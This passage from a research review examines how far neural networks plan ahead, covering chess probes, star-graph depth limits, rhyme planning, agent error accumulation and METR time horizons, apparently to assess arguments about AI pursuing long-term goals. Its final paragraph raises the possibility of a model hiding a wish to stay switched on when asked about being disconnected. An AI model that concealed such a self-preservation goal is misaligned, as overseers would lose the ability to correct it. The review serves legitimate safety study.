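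Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where lookahead would matter. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500, discarding those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong. For the overwriting test, they looked for small changes to a position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but barely affected the weaker network's.

As described earlier, overwriting the landing square of the third half-move could lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most damaging of 61 other squares in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to lowering 50% to about 37%.

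They also found part of the route by which the later move influences the present one. In a transformer, components called attention heads copy information from one position to another. One head in the twelfth layer often does this from the landing square of the third half-move to the landing square of the first. For each position, 4,096 numbers specify how much information this head passes between each pair of squares. Setting the one that links those two landing squares to zero could lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Setting all the others to zero had a much smaller effect.

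Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook is due to land on a square two turns from now, the network seems to use its rook heads to compute what a rook there would attack. The researchers blocked information from leaving that square through the heads for the right piece. In 60% of puzzles, this reduced Leela's confidence in the correct move by at least as much as in the previous test. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

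The probe's 92% accuracy also stands up to a check. A probe can sometimes learn to solve a problem by itself, whatever the network is doing, but the same kind of probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights predicted only 15% of the moves.

These results come from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the square Leela has just moved to, usually because Leela has sacrificed a piece there. The evidence for lookahead was weaker in puzzles where the opponent replied elsewhere, so Leela may have some machinery specialised for sacrifices.

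Cruz extended the tests to the fifth and seventh half-moves, which are the network's own third and fourth moves. Overwriting the landing square of the fifth half-move affected Leela's choice in most types of puzzle. The effect was strong when each of the opponent's first two replies landed on the square Leela had just moved to, but it nearly vanished when Leela's third move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. At the seventh half-move, the probe's accuracy was low, though still better than on a random network, and Cruz thinks this is close to Leela's limit. His longest puzzles ran to seven half-moves, so he could not test for lookahead beyond that.

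Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with a second plausible line of play. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one line, the network often switched to the other. This is some evidence of search, though choosing between two promising lines takes much less search than examining thousands of positions, as a chess program does.

### Patterns or steps?

The commenter who suspected that Leela recognises multi-move patterns later tested the idea on chess compositions, which are puzzles invented rather than taken from games. Composers design them to be hard to guess, and they look unlike the games Leela learned from. From almost 194,000 compositions, the commenter kept 1,895 that had exactly one winning move. About two-thirds of these were forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

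Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the checkmate puzzles, and did somewhat better on the longer checkmates. If it had been stepping through the moves, the longer ones should have been harder, as they are for people and for search programs.

Leela also estimates who will win. A player who had seen the checkmate would have been certain of winning, but Leela gave the winning side only about a 40% chance in the puzzles it solved, however long the checkmate took, and about 30% in those it missed. When the winning side was far behind in pieces, the estimate dropped almost to zero, even in puzzles where Leela had picked the winning move.

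Jenner replied that the compositions were probably so hard that Leela often found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural. For this reason, his team had discarded puzzles that the weaker network could solve. If the weaker network misses a move and Leela finds it, that is some evidence that Leela has noticed the tactic. He also thought it quite plausible that lookahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. The commenter accepted that Leela might combine patterns with a little lookahead, but thought the results ruled out deliberate calculation as a major source of its strength. Jenner considered "ruled out" too strong for such a specialised set of puzzles.

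The finding about length is weaker evidence against short lookahead than it seems. A checkmate in n moves takes 2n − 1 half-moves, so a network that looks seven half-moves ahead could see the end of a checkmate in four but not of a checkmate in five. It would have to rely on patterns for anything longer than four moves, so puzzles beyond that length need not be harder. As the commenter suggested, shorter checkmates may also have more surprising first moves, because the composer has fewer later moves to make clever. A fairer test would compare checkmates in two, three and four moves whose first moves are equally surprising.

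Leela's estimates of its winning chances suggest that it can find the first move of a checkmate without detecting that the move wins. Jenner and his team showed that information about a later move affects the current one, but they did not show that Leela follows a line to its end and evaluates the result. Seven half-moves is therefore the furthest ahead that researchers have found a future move to have some influence, and Leela's reliable calculation probably stops well short of that.

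### Boxes in a warehouse

Leela has to choose each move in a single pass, but a network that carries its activations over from one move to the next can keep working on the same plan. Two groups studied such a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Planning helps in Sokoban because a single wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

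Taufeeque and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, confirmed an earlier finding that the network solves more levels if it can do extra rounds of computation before it acts. They also found that in difficult situations it sometimes paces in circles, which gives it extra rounds before it commits to a push. Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read the network's plan from its activations, which indicated, for each square, the direction in which the network would later push a box off it. When the researchers altered this plan, the network's behaviour changed to match.

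Such a map can show a box's whole route to its target, so it has no obvious limit of three or seven moves. The network learned by trial and error from rewards, without a built-in planning procedure. However, it improves its plans over several rounds and keeps the results in its activations, so the plans are not strictly the product of one pass. The same ability makes some researchers uneasy about language models that reuse their layers or store activations in memory.

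### Counting steps on a star

Language models are harder to test, because a model that continues a text sensibly may be planning or may be following familiar phrases. The eight-step figure mentioned earlier comes from *The Depth Ceiling*, in which Xu and colleagues used a puzzle with no familiar phrases or useful hints.

The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph, like a depot with several roads leading out of it, each passing through the same number of villages. The model receives a list of pairs of neighbouring places in random order, with random numbers for names. It is also told which place is the depot and which village, at the end of one of the roads, is the destination. It has to name the first village on the way there.

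For example, suppose the depot is 7, the destination is 4, and the list includes the links 9–4, 7–2 and 2–9. We can trace the road back from 4 to 9 to 2, which is next to the depot, so the answer is 2. All the roads look the same from the depot, so a model that doesn't trace the links can only guess. The depth of the puzzle is the number of villages on each road. Xu and colleagues started at three, because with two villages the answer is simply the destination's neighbour.

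Each model trained on puzzles of a single depth, with only the final answer to learn from. A nearly correct trace therefore earned no credit, and the model had no easier puzzles to learn the method from.

They scored models by

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where k is the number of roads. Guessing gives a skill of 0 and perfect answers give 1. They credited a model with a given depth if it clearly beat guessing with at least one of five road counts (two, three, four, five or ten). "Clearly" meant a result that guessing would produce at most once in 100,000 tries.

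| Model | How it learned the puzzle | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer with eight layers | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuning | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Fine-tuning means further training of an existing model. GPT-4o is vastly larger than the small transformer, which has 1.6 million parameters, but it managed only two more steps. Size helped much more on puzzles with more roads. The small transformer could not solve puzzles with ten roads even at depth three, while Qwen 2.5-7B solved them perfectly. Giving the small transformer 16 or 32 layers did not get it to depth four. The number of places on the map was not the obstacle either, since GPT-4o solved a puzzle of depth three with 31 places but failed on one of depth six with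 13.

A model first learned to name any village next to the depot, which is no better than guessing. Then it either suddenly began to answer almost perfectly or memorised its training puzzles and stopped improving on new ones. Results near the limit were inconsistent. At depth five, GPT-4o mastered puzzles with two, three, five and ten roads but not with four, while Qwen 3-32B mastered only those with four and five. There is no obvious reason why four roads should be harder than ten, so luck probably plays some part in whether a training run finds the method, and more runs might raise the limit a little.

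GPT-5.4 reached depth seven when Xu and colleagues turned off its written reasoning, so that it had to answer at once. Its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six, so it was making many mistakes before it reached its limit. Without the solved examples, it reached only depth five. Seven is probably a lower bound on what it could learn, because OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune GPT-5.4, and fine-tuning usually helped the other models.

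### Finding a method and carrying it out

Models trained only at depth five could beat guessing on new puzzles up to depth eight, though one passage in the paper implies depth nine for GPT-4o. Models trained directly on depths six, seven or eight never did better than guessing. The models could evidently apply the method at depths where they could not discover it through training.

The successful models' mistakes support the same conclusion. On deeper puzzles, they often named a village on the correct road that was not the first one. These mistakes made up 95% of all errors for Qwen 2.5-7B. It looks as though the model worked backward from the destination along the right road and ran out of layers before reaching the first village. The researchers could partly observe this process in the small transformer, where early layers attended to the destination and later layers to places closer to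 the depot. This network, at least, seems to have learned a real step-by-step procedure.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues also trained models in the same study to reason in writing, listing the villages one at a time from the destination back to the depot. After only about 20 updates to their weights, the larger models almost perfectly solved puzzles of depth 20, the greatest depth tested.

This comparison changed two things at once. The models could reread their earlier steps, and training corrected every step instead of only the last. A further experiment helps separate these effects. The researchers taught the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples until it had to answer immediately. With two roads, it reached depth six without writing out any steps, twice its previous limit. With three or more roads, it still could not get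 beyond depth three. Step-by-step teaching can therefore help a network plan further ahead without writing, at least until the network's size limits it.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2025) found longer lookahead with a different training mix. According to Xu and colleagues, small transformers trained on shallow and deep problems together learned to plan almost perfectly for at least 15 steps in a single pass. Deeper problems need only more rounds of the same computation, so a network can learn one round from easy problems and repeat it. The 15-step result shows that the transformer design does not itself impose a limit of five or eight steps.

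GPT-5.4 reached only seven steps, even though the training of ordinary language models also mixes easy and hard problems and might be expected to have the same effect. This may be because ordinary text rarely requires a model to follow a long chain of links before producing the next word, and a model that reasons in writing can write down the steps when needed. If so, a developer who trained a large model to plan without writing could probably get much deeper plans, at least on problems as regular as these.

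### Planning a rhyme

Star graphs measure how far ahead models can plan when a puzzle requires it, while poetry gives some idea of how far ahead they plan when they don't need to.

The best-known example is from Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. As Hanna and Ameisen recount, the model continued a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" guided both the rhyme and the words that led up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues altered that representation, both changed. "Rabbit" is the seventh word of the second line, so the plan covered about seven words.

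Hanna and Ameisen use this example to set a strict standard for latent planning. A model must represent a future word or idea, and that representation must cause the model both to produce the word later and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. They tested Alibaba's Qwen 3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", a model has to take account of a noun it has not yet written.

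Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. The smallest always wrote "a". When the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun, the models became less likely to write "an". When they made those features five times stronger, medium-sized models that had failed did much better. The ability grows with scale, but in this test it reached only one word beyond the next.

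The results for couplets were less impressive. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers changed the models' representation of the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, so they were carrying a sound forward through the whole second line. But the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. In a small minority of couplets, the model prepared for a particular word shortly before writing it, as with "night" in the phrase "in the night".

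Claude 3.5 Haiku therefore seems to plan further ahead than these Qwen models. The difference might be due to size or training. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary next-word training does little to encourage planning, because the training text supplies the correct next word even after the model has predicted the wrong one. Leading models now get much more reinforcement learning, in which they continue from their own earlier outputs, so the results for the Qwen models may understate how far ahead current systems plan.

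### Foresight during written reasoning

A model that reasons in writing might still represent internally where its reasoning is going before writing it out. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tested this with probes on 12 kinds of task. (The lead author is not the Xu of the star-graph study.) They used Qwen 3-32B and a smaller model they had trained with reinforcement learning to reason well on these tasks.

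In one task, the model had to determine whether a certain digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. All the digits were in the prompt, so a model with enough lookahead could have computed the answer before it began to write, but this one apparently did not. After the smaller model had counted all but one of the digits in writing, a probe on its activations predicted the final answer with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. After the last digit, accuracy rose to 97%. The results for Qwen 3-32B were almost the same.

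On questions of common sense and general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few words of reasoning. These early predictions were usually less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning, so they may not reflect long-range planning. Xu, Yu and colleagues think the activations held a rough guess at the answer, and the model still had to do the reasoning.

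They also tried to predict the smaller model's next words with a probe. For the next two positions, the true word was among the probe's top five predictions more than half the time. Accuracy generally fell from there to the eighth word, the furthest they tested, but stayed higher on tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern. They used another probe to predict how long the reasoning would be. This mostly failed, except on tasks where the length depends on the length of the question, which is part of the model's input.

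### Foresight in stories

These studies measure lookahead in words or links, but a model might plan in larger units. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for plans measured in events. They collected 500 long stories from each of four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Another language model, GPT-6 Sol, marked the main events and labeled each as changing a character's mind, a relationship, the outside world, or more than one of these. Human readers checked a sample and agreed with most of its choices.

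The researchers used probes at the end of each event to predict what kinds of change would come next. In all four models, the probes' predictions were better than predictions based on each category's overall frequency for at least the next four events, or roughly a third of an average story of about 12 events.

But part of that success could come from the story so far. A reader who has just finished a scene about a bitter quarrel can guess that a character's relationships will change again soon, without knowing the author's plans. To account for this, Jung and colleagues also made predictions from the text alone. The probes clearly beat these predictions only for the next event. For later events, the activations may contain no more than the story already implies, although better methods might find more.

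The researchers then pushed one model's activations throughout each story in the direction that the probe associated with a change in relationships. A fairly strong push raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the opposite way lowered it by 24. So the direction influences what the model writes, but the experiment does not show that the model normally uses it to plan its next event, since the push was constant and also changed other kinds of event. The same method failed on another model, even though the probes had worked at least as well there.

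### What the numbers can bear

The step counts in these results, which range from one to 15, are not directly comparable because a half-move in chess, a link on a map, a word in a poem and an event in a story look ahead by very different amounts. Even the star-graph figures depend on a counting convention, since at depth three the answer is only two links back from the destination. None of these counts can be converted into a length of time, because a single step in a plan can stand for a month's work.

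Several of the numbers are lower bounds. Cruz had no puzzles longer than seven half-moves, researchers tested written routes on the star graph only up to 20 steps, and nobody outside OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-5.4. But the numbers also overstate how far networks can look ahead reliably, because they record the furthest depth at which researchers could detect any effect. GPT-5.4 was already unreliable at depth six, so an agent that had to get a plan right would have to stop earlier.

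A probe can find information that the network never uses, or information that does not amount to a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict the model's output many tokens ahead, even though the model only has to add two each time. Overwriting activations gives better evidence, but it can miss plans that are spread over many parts of a network. For instance, Cruz's probes found some information about the opponent's moves, but overwriting the activations at the squares for those moves had little direct effect. Failing to find a long plan is therefore only moderate evidence that there isn't one.

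The second premise of the five-step argument, that networks work out consequences only a few steps ahead, is therefore a reasonable description of the models that researchers have tested. It is much weaker as a prediction, because the star-graph work suggests that networks can carry out deeper plans than they usually discover.

A leading model that traced 20 or more links at once, without special training on the puzzle, would also overturn the description. GPT-6 Astra is an obvious candidate for the test because of its reported looped layers and its strong results on the informal arithmetic test described earlier. Finding a long plan in a practical setting would matter even more. Suppose researchers found that the shop agent, while applying for its licence in March, already represented the kiosk's opening in September, though neither its instructions nor its notes mentioned a kiosk. If changing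 that representation stopped the application, the agent would be planning six months ahead in a single pass, perhaps in only three or four steps. The experiments so far, on chess positions, small maps, couplets and short stories, could not have found such a plan.

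## Whether chaining produces effective long-range action

Experiments have given mixed results on how well agents chain short plans together to pursue long-term goals. In some, models wrote out possible futures and then ignored them, or took a bad first step and never recovered. In others, agents completed very long tasks with few mistakes.

### Written lookahead that models ignore

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, used the four-in-a-row game in which van Opheusden and colleagues had measured human planning. They entered 27 language models in a tournament where every pair played four games. Outsiders can see only summaries of the reasoning for 13 of the models, so the analysis covered the 9,696 complete reasoning traces from the other 14.

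GPT-5 turned each trace into a search tree. If a model wrote that it might play in the centre, the opponent could then block on the left, and it would answer on the right, the tree had a branch three plies (half-moves) deep. A person also transcribed 140 of the traces by hand, and GPT-5's maximum depth matched the person's in 98.6% of them.

The models' trees were shallow, with an average maximum depth of 1.78 plies (1.00 to 3.48 for individual models), compared with four to six for people. The comparison is loose because the models' depth was measured from what they wrote, while the human depth was estimated using a computer model fitted to people's moves.

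Models that searched more won more games, but the benefit seemed to come from breadth, meaning the number of first moves they considered. After accounting for breadth, Chen and colleagues found that depth did not help predict wins. They could easily have missed a small benefit from depth, because they had only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together.

They also tested whether the models used the deeper lines of play that the models wrote. They scored positions by simple features, such as central pieces and unblocked threes in a row, and tried to predict each move from the model's own search tree. One predictor scored the positions at the ends of the lines and worked back, assuming each player would choose the best option. A "myopic" predictor scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. If a model's tree contains a move that looks strong but loses to a reply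 in the tree, and a safe move that looks weaker, the first predictor predicts the safe move and the myopic one predicts the losing move.

The myopic predictor fit better for all 13 models that had enough data. On turns where only one of the two predictors was right, the myopic one was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. Another predictor could give deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best weight was close to zero for every model. With a more general set of features, three models had weights of 0.21, 0.23 and 0.44, so some models may use part of their lookahead.

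A player that is myopic in this sense can still detect danger, because its score for a position includes the opponent's threats. The models that gave those threats more weight, and so in effect relied on a value function, won more often.

Finally, the researchers deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Also deleting everything about the chosen move changed the move in 32%, 39% and 60% of turns, so the models were using what they had written. But restoring only the paragraphs that mentioned the candidate move and no later moves cut the rate of changed moves to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring paragraphs about the opponent's replies lowered the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

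This deletion test can miss deeper text that shaped the model's verdicts. A paragraph that says "the centre looks strong" mentions only the candidate move, so it would be restored even if the model had reached that verdict by working through several replies. The test therefore shows only that the final choice doesn't need the deeper text once the verdicts are available. The fitted predictors don't have this problem, and they support the same conclusion.

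Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring deep lines might be sensible if a model's predictions of distant positions are unreliable. They note that they studied a single game, but their results are a good reason not to assume that an agent with a detailed written plan is acting on the distant parts of it.

### Bad first steps

A value estimate is most likely to mislead an agent when a first step looks attractive but can't lead to the goal. For example, the shop agent might sign a cheap one-year lease at the station before finding out that the council bans food sales there, and forty calls of competent work on the kiosk would not fix the problem.

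Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied such mistakes with questions that an agent answers by following links between facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. They gave the agent a set of linked facts that always contained a route to the answer, so it could not fail for lack of information. Most of the diagnosis used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards.

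An agent that always followed the link with the best immediate score fell for 56% of the traps the researchers had set at the first step. Its first error came at step 1.6 on average, and it recovered from that error only 5% of the time. Keeping several promising routes open raised the share of traps it fell for to 72%, because it still ranked the routes by immediate scores. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced them to take a correct first step, and all failed when forced into a trap.

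The paper's remedy, FLARE, simulates routes up to three steps ahead. A language model scores whole routes, and FLARE uses those scores to rate the first steps. The agent takes one step and plans again. It fell into 18% of the traps and recovered from 30% of first errors. On one set of questions, FLARE raised average accuracy across several models and agent designs from 59.8% to 71.8%.

FLARE chains short plans together. Its success suggests that chaining works badly when an agent picks each step because it seems best at the moment, and better when the agent checks a few steps ahead and can still revise its plan.

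Wang and colleagues also prove that, however an agent scores single steps, someone could construct a world in which following the scores earns nothing. The proof allows any mismatch between the scores and the world, so an agent whose scores already reflect what usually happens later has a problem only when the world is unusual. Training can apparently produce such scores. On simulated household tasks, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for an untrained agent with FLARE and 61.3% for the untrained agent alone.

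### A notepad that didn't help

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested whether keeping notes improves an agent's performance. Its 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. One scaffold ran a plain loop in which the agent reasoned, acted and read the result. Another added a notepad, whose contents the agent saw on every turn. Ten open models tried each task three times with each scaffold, completing 23,392 attempts.

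On tasks longer than half an hour, the notepad helped none of the ten models. The researchers scored each attempt by the weighted share of the task's parts that the agent completed. Adding the notepad lowered this score by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral 24B. Two other models lost 0.08 and 0.06, and the remaining six lost between nothing and 0.03. (The paper counts six models as harmed and four as unaffected, but three models with the same rounded loss of 0.03 fall on different sides of that line.)

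Khanal and colleagues think the notes used up steps and space. They allowed each attempt only 70 steps and 120,000 tokens of input, so taking notes left less room for the rest of the task. The notes also added little, because the plain loop already showed the agent its conversation so far. The shop agent's situation differs because, by December, the scaffold has long since condensed the conversations from March. The study is good evidence that a notepad can be a burden on a task of a few hours, but much weaker evidence about year-long projects or about leading proprietary models, which it did not include.

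In the same study, the models in the plain loop completed 76.3% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% of those that take two hours or more. The decline was much steeper in software than in document processing, where the partial score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. One reason may be that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes can require only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length requires 15 to 25.

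### How errors accumulate

Barak and Edelman's arithmetic about dead ends in training also applies to an agent at work. If each step succeeds with probability p and one mistake ruins the whole project, the number of steps that half of all runs survive is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Success per step | Steps that half of runs survive | Chance of completing the 200-action kiosk project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | less than one in a billion |
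| 99% | about 69 | 13% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 82% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 98% |

Raising an agent's per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes its runs ten times as long, though the gain on a test of single steps is only 0.9 percentage points. An agent can get the same improvement by catching its mistakes. If it errs once in 100 steps but notices and repairs nine in ten errors before they do harm, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. That moves the agent from the second row of the table to the third without looking any further ahead.

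An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. If the shop agent orders 500 crates instead of 50, it might reread the order and see nothing wrong. An invoice for ten times the usual amount is more likely to alert it.

Nearly all the benefit of dividing a long task into parts comes from checking each part, so that a failed one can be retried. Khanal and colleagues recommend restarting the agent at each boundary between parts, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards the 92.9% it achieves on short ones. But if a task has four parts and the agent gets one attempt at each, its chance of completing all four is 0.929^4, or about 74%, which is lower than the original 79.8%. If something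 reliably detects failures and the agent gets one independent retry for each part, the chance rises to about 98%.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. Khanal and colleagues found that success often fell faster than this predicts. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 76% of short tasks. From this, they roughly estimated that it would complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22%. They think one error makes later errors more likely. This can lower success when an agent could have recovered from a single error, but it can't explain failures where the first error was already fatal. Another possible explanation is that the longer tasks contained harder steps.

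### Following a plan for a thousand steps

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence that a model's errors make further errors more likely. They wanted to measure how long models can carry out a plan when they don't have to devise one. They gave each model a list of common words paired with numbers. On every turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

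Most of the models got the first turn right every time. But without written reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen and Gemma models in this test, had a 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. By the formula above, its average error rate was at least 4.5% per turn, so the models were getting worse as they went on.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a completely correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more false answers the history contained, the more mistakes the models made. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and it did not go away in larger models. For the shop agent, it would mean that errors in the April accounts make new errors more likely in May.

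Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to give the right answer instead of continuing the pattern. Another possibility is that each turn started with fresh reasoning, because the earlier reasoning had been removed from the context. This may be relevant to the notepad results, because Khanal's team had switched off extended reasoning in its Qwen3 models.

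Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. When the researchers named several words at once, some very large models could not reliably add even two numbers to the total without written reasoning. With it, DeepSeek R1 could add about 200 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 1,000, each succeeding at least 80% of the time. If errors are equally likely at every step, completing 1,000 steps 80% of the time means making about one uncorrected error every 4,500 steps.

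These 2025 models show that a chain of a thousand steps need not break down. But the task was deliberately simple, since the models repeated one operation and were given the plan. An agent this reliable could carry out the kiosk project if somebody gave it 200 correct instructions, but it might still choose the wrong project.

### Tasks that take people days

METR's measurements come closer to real work, because the agents have to work out for themselves how to complete tasks such as writing and debugging software. By May 2026, METR had measured a time horizon of at least 16 hours, at a 50% success rate, for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few tasks of that length.

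In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title also states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The article reports that task lengths in the original plot doubled every four months.

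This is the best evidence that chaining works on tasks far longer than anything a model could plan in one pass. But growth in task length doesn't show that agents are planning further ahead. In the simple formula, halving the rate of uncorrected errors doubles the number of steps an agent can complete before failing, with no change in planning depth. Better tools or a better scaffold could have the same effect. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold, and describes measuring how much of the ability comes from the model and how much from the scaffold as an open problem.

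Human time is also an uneven measure of how difficult tasks are for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks became hardly any more difficult for AI between about two and 30 minutes of human time, but steadily more difficult after that. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

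Agents may also do worse outside benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that tests with clear pass marks leave out much of the messiness of real work. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research tasks that agents completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The stricter success rate doesn't explain the difference, because with a constant error rate, an 80% horizon would be about a third as long as a 50% one but would grow at the same pace. However, the data cover only a few months at one company, and agents at OpenAI may have been getting harder work as they improved.

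METR's new open-ended tasks suggest a more specific weakness, on work whose success is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, and it is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to appear. An agent deciding whether to open a kiosk faces this problem, since it may not know for months whether the decision was good.

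### How shallow search can finish long tasks

Because the shop agent replans after each result, it doesn't need to predict how the station manager will respond to its deposit. If the response reveals a mistake, the agent can often fix it, as a programmer can when a test fails. Much of the work is also familiar. If the agent can treat routines such as negotiating a lease as single steps, a project of 200 actions might require only ten real decisions.

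A board game offers much less of this help. The player also sees the opponent's reply before moving again, but can't take back the move that led to it. Wang and colleagues' link-following agents were also stuck after a bad first step. This probably explains a good part of the difference between these results and METR's, though the studies also used different models and tasks.

The number of steps alone is evidently a poor guide to difficulty. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, describe agents that reliably move one coloured block but always fail when the task takes three moves in a row, while web agents cope with similar numbers of steps. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 and Claude models, planning and memory failures came to dominate as tasks grew longer. These causes were assigned by an automated judge, whose labels closely matched those of human experts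 in a check of 40 runs. So even fairly strong models still need planning and memory when they have feedback and familiar routines.

This method of lengthening tasks can't separate the explanations, however. Inserting extra steps into a task gives the agent more chances to make mistakes and also more to plan. Joining several independent tasks mostly adds things to remember.

A better experiment would keep the number of actions fixed. Researchers could give the same agent many simulated kiosk projects of 200 actions each and independently vary four conditions: whether the agent sees results after every action or only after every 20, whether it can undo its mistakes, whether the business follows ordinary rules or invented ones (such as rent falling whenever sales rise), and whether the best first choice depends on something two steps later or 50 steps later.

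If success fell mainly when results came late, the agent had been relying on feedback. A drop when the agent could no longer undo its actions would suggest that it had relied on correcting mistakes, and a drop under the invented rules would suggest that it had relied on familiar routines. If the agent failed mainly when early choices depended on much later events, planning depth would be the limit, and more feedback would help only if it came before the agent had committed to those choices.

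Suppose instead that the agent chose well even with distant dependencies, invented rules and no way to undo a mistake. The researchers could then use the deletion test from four-in-a-row, removing every mention of later events from the agent's notes before it chose, along with any judgments based on them. If its choices got worse, the written plan had been guiding them. If they stayed just as good, even though the agent couldn't write the plan again, it must have been anticipating those events without the text.

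## Whether chained agents hold one goal over time

An agent that finishes a 200-action project has shown persistence by working through setbacks, but not necessarily coherence, which Chen and colleagues define in *The Horizon Gap* as keeping one's actions consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Both are separate from goal scope, because an agent can work persistently and coherently towards something due in an hour.

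The shop agent could have any one of these without the others. If it rang the station manager 50 times about a pitch that someone else had already rented, it would be persistent, but the calls would do nothing for December's balance. If it handled a single delivery perfectly but ignored everything after it, it would be coherent with a very short goal scope. An agent whose choices favoured December's balance might still give up on the kiosk after the first refusal.

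Long tasks test persistence more than they test the other two, because the scaffold repeats the goal in every call and a failed test or an angry email often shows the agent that it has gone wrong. To learn whether agents hold a goal, researchers have to look at how they fail and what they do when something diverts them from it.

### Whether models fail the same way twice

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AI is more likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They gave models each question at least 30 times and split the resulting error into two parts:

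error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. Incoherence over a set of questions is the total variance divided by the total error. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means all its error comes from variance.

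In the coding experiments, each attempt was scored by which automated tests it passed. Suppose a model tries to repair a program 30 times and one test passes in 27 of them. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.9. The average squared error is 0.1, made up of a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so here it is 90%. If the test passes only three times, the average squared error is 0.9 and the variance is still 0.09, so incoherence is 10%. For a single test, incoherence therefore equals the pass rate, which means that the less often a model fails a test, the more incoherent its failures are rated.

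The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety, though not every model did every task. Throughout, incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned longer or took more actions. Open-ended safety questions have no correct answer, so for those the researchers measured only how much the answers varied. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time to a question about being disconnected. One would expect more consistent answers from a model with a settled wish to stay switched on, unless it was hiding that wish.

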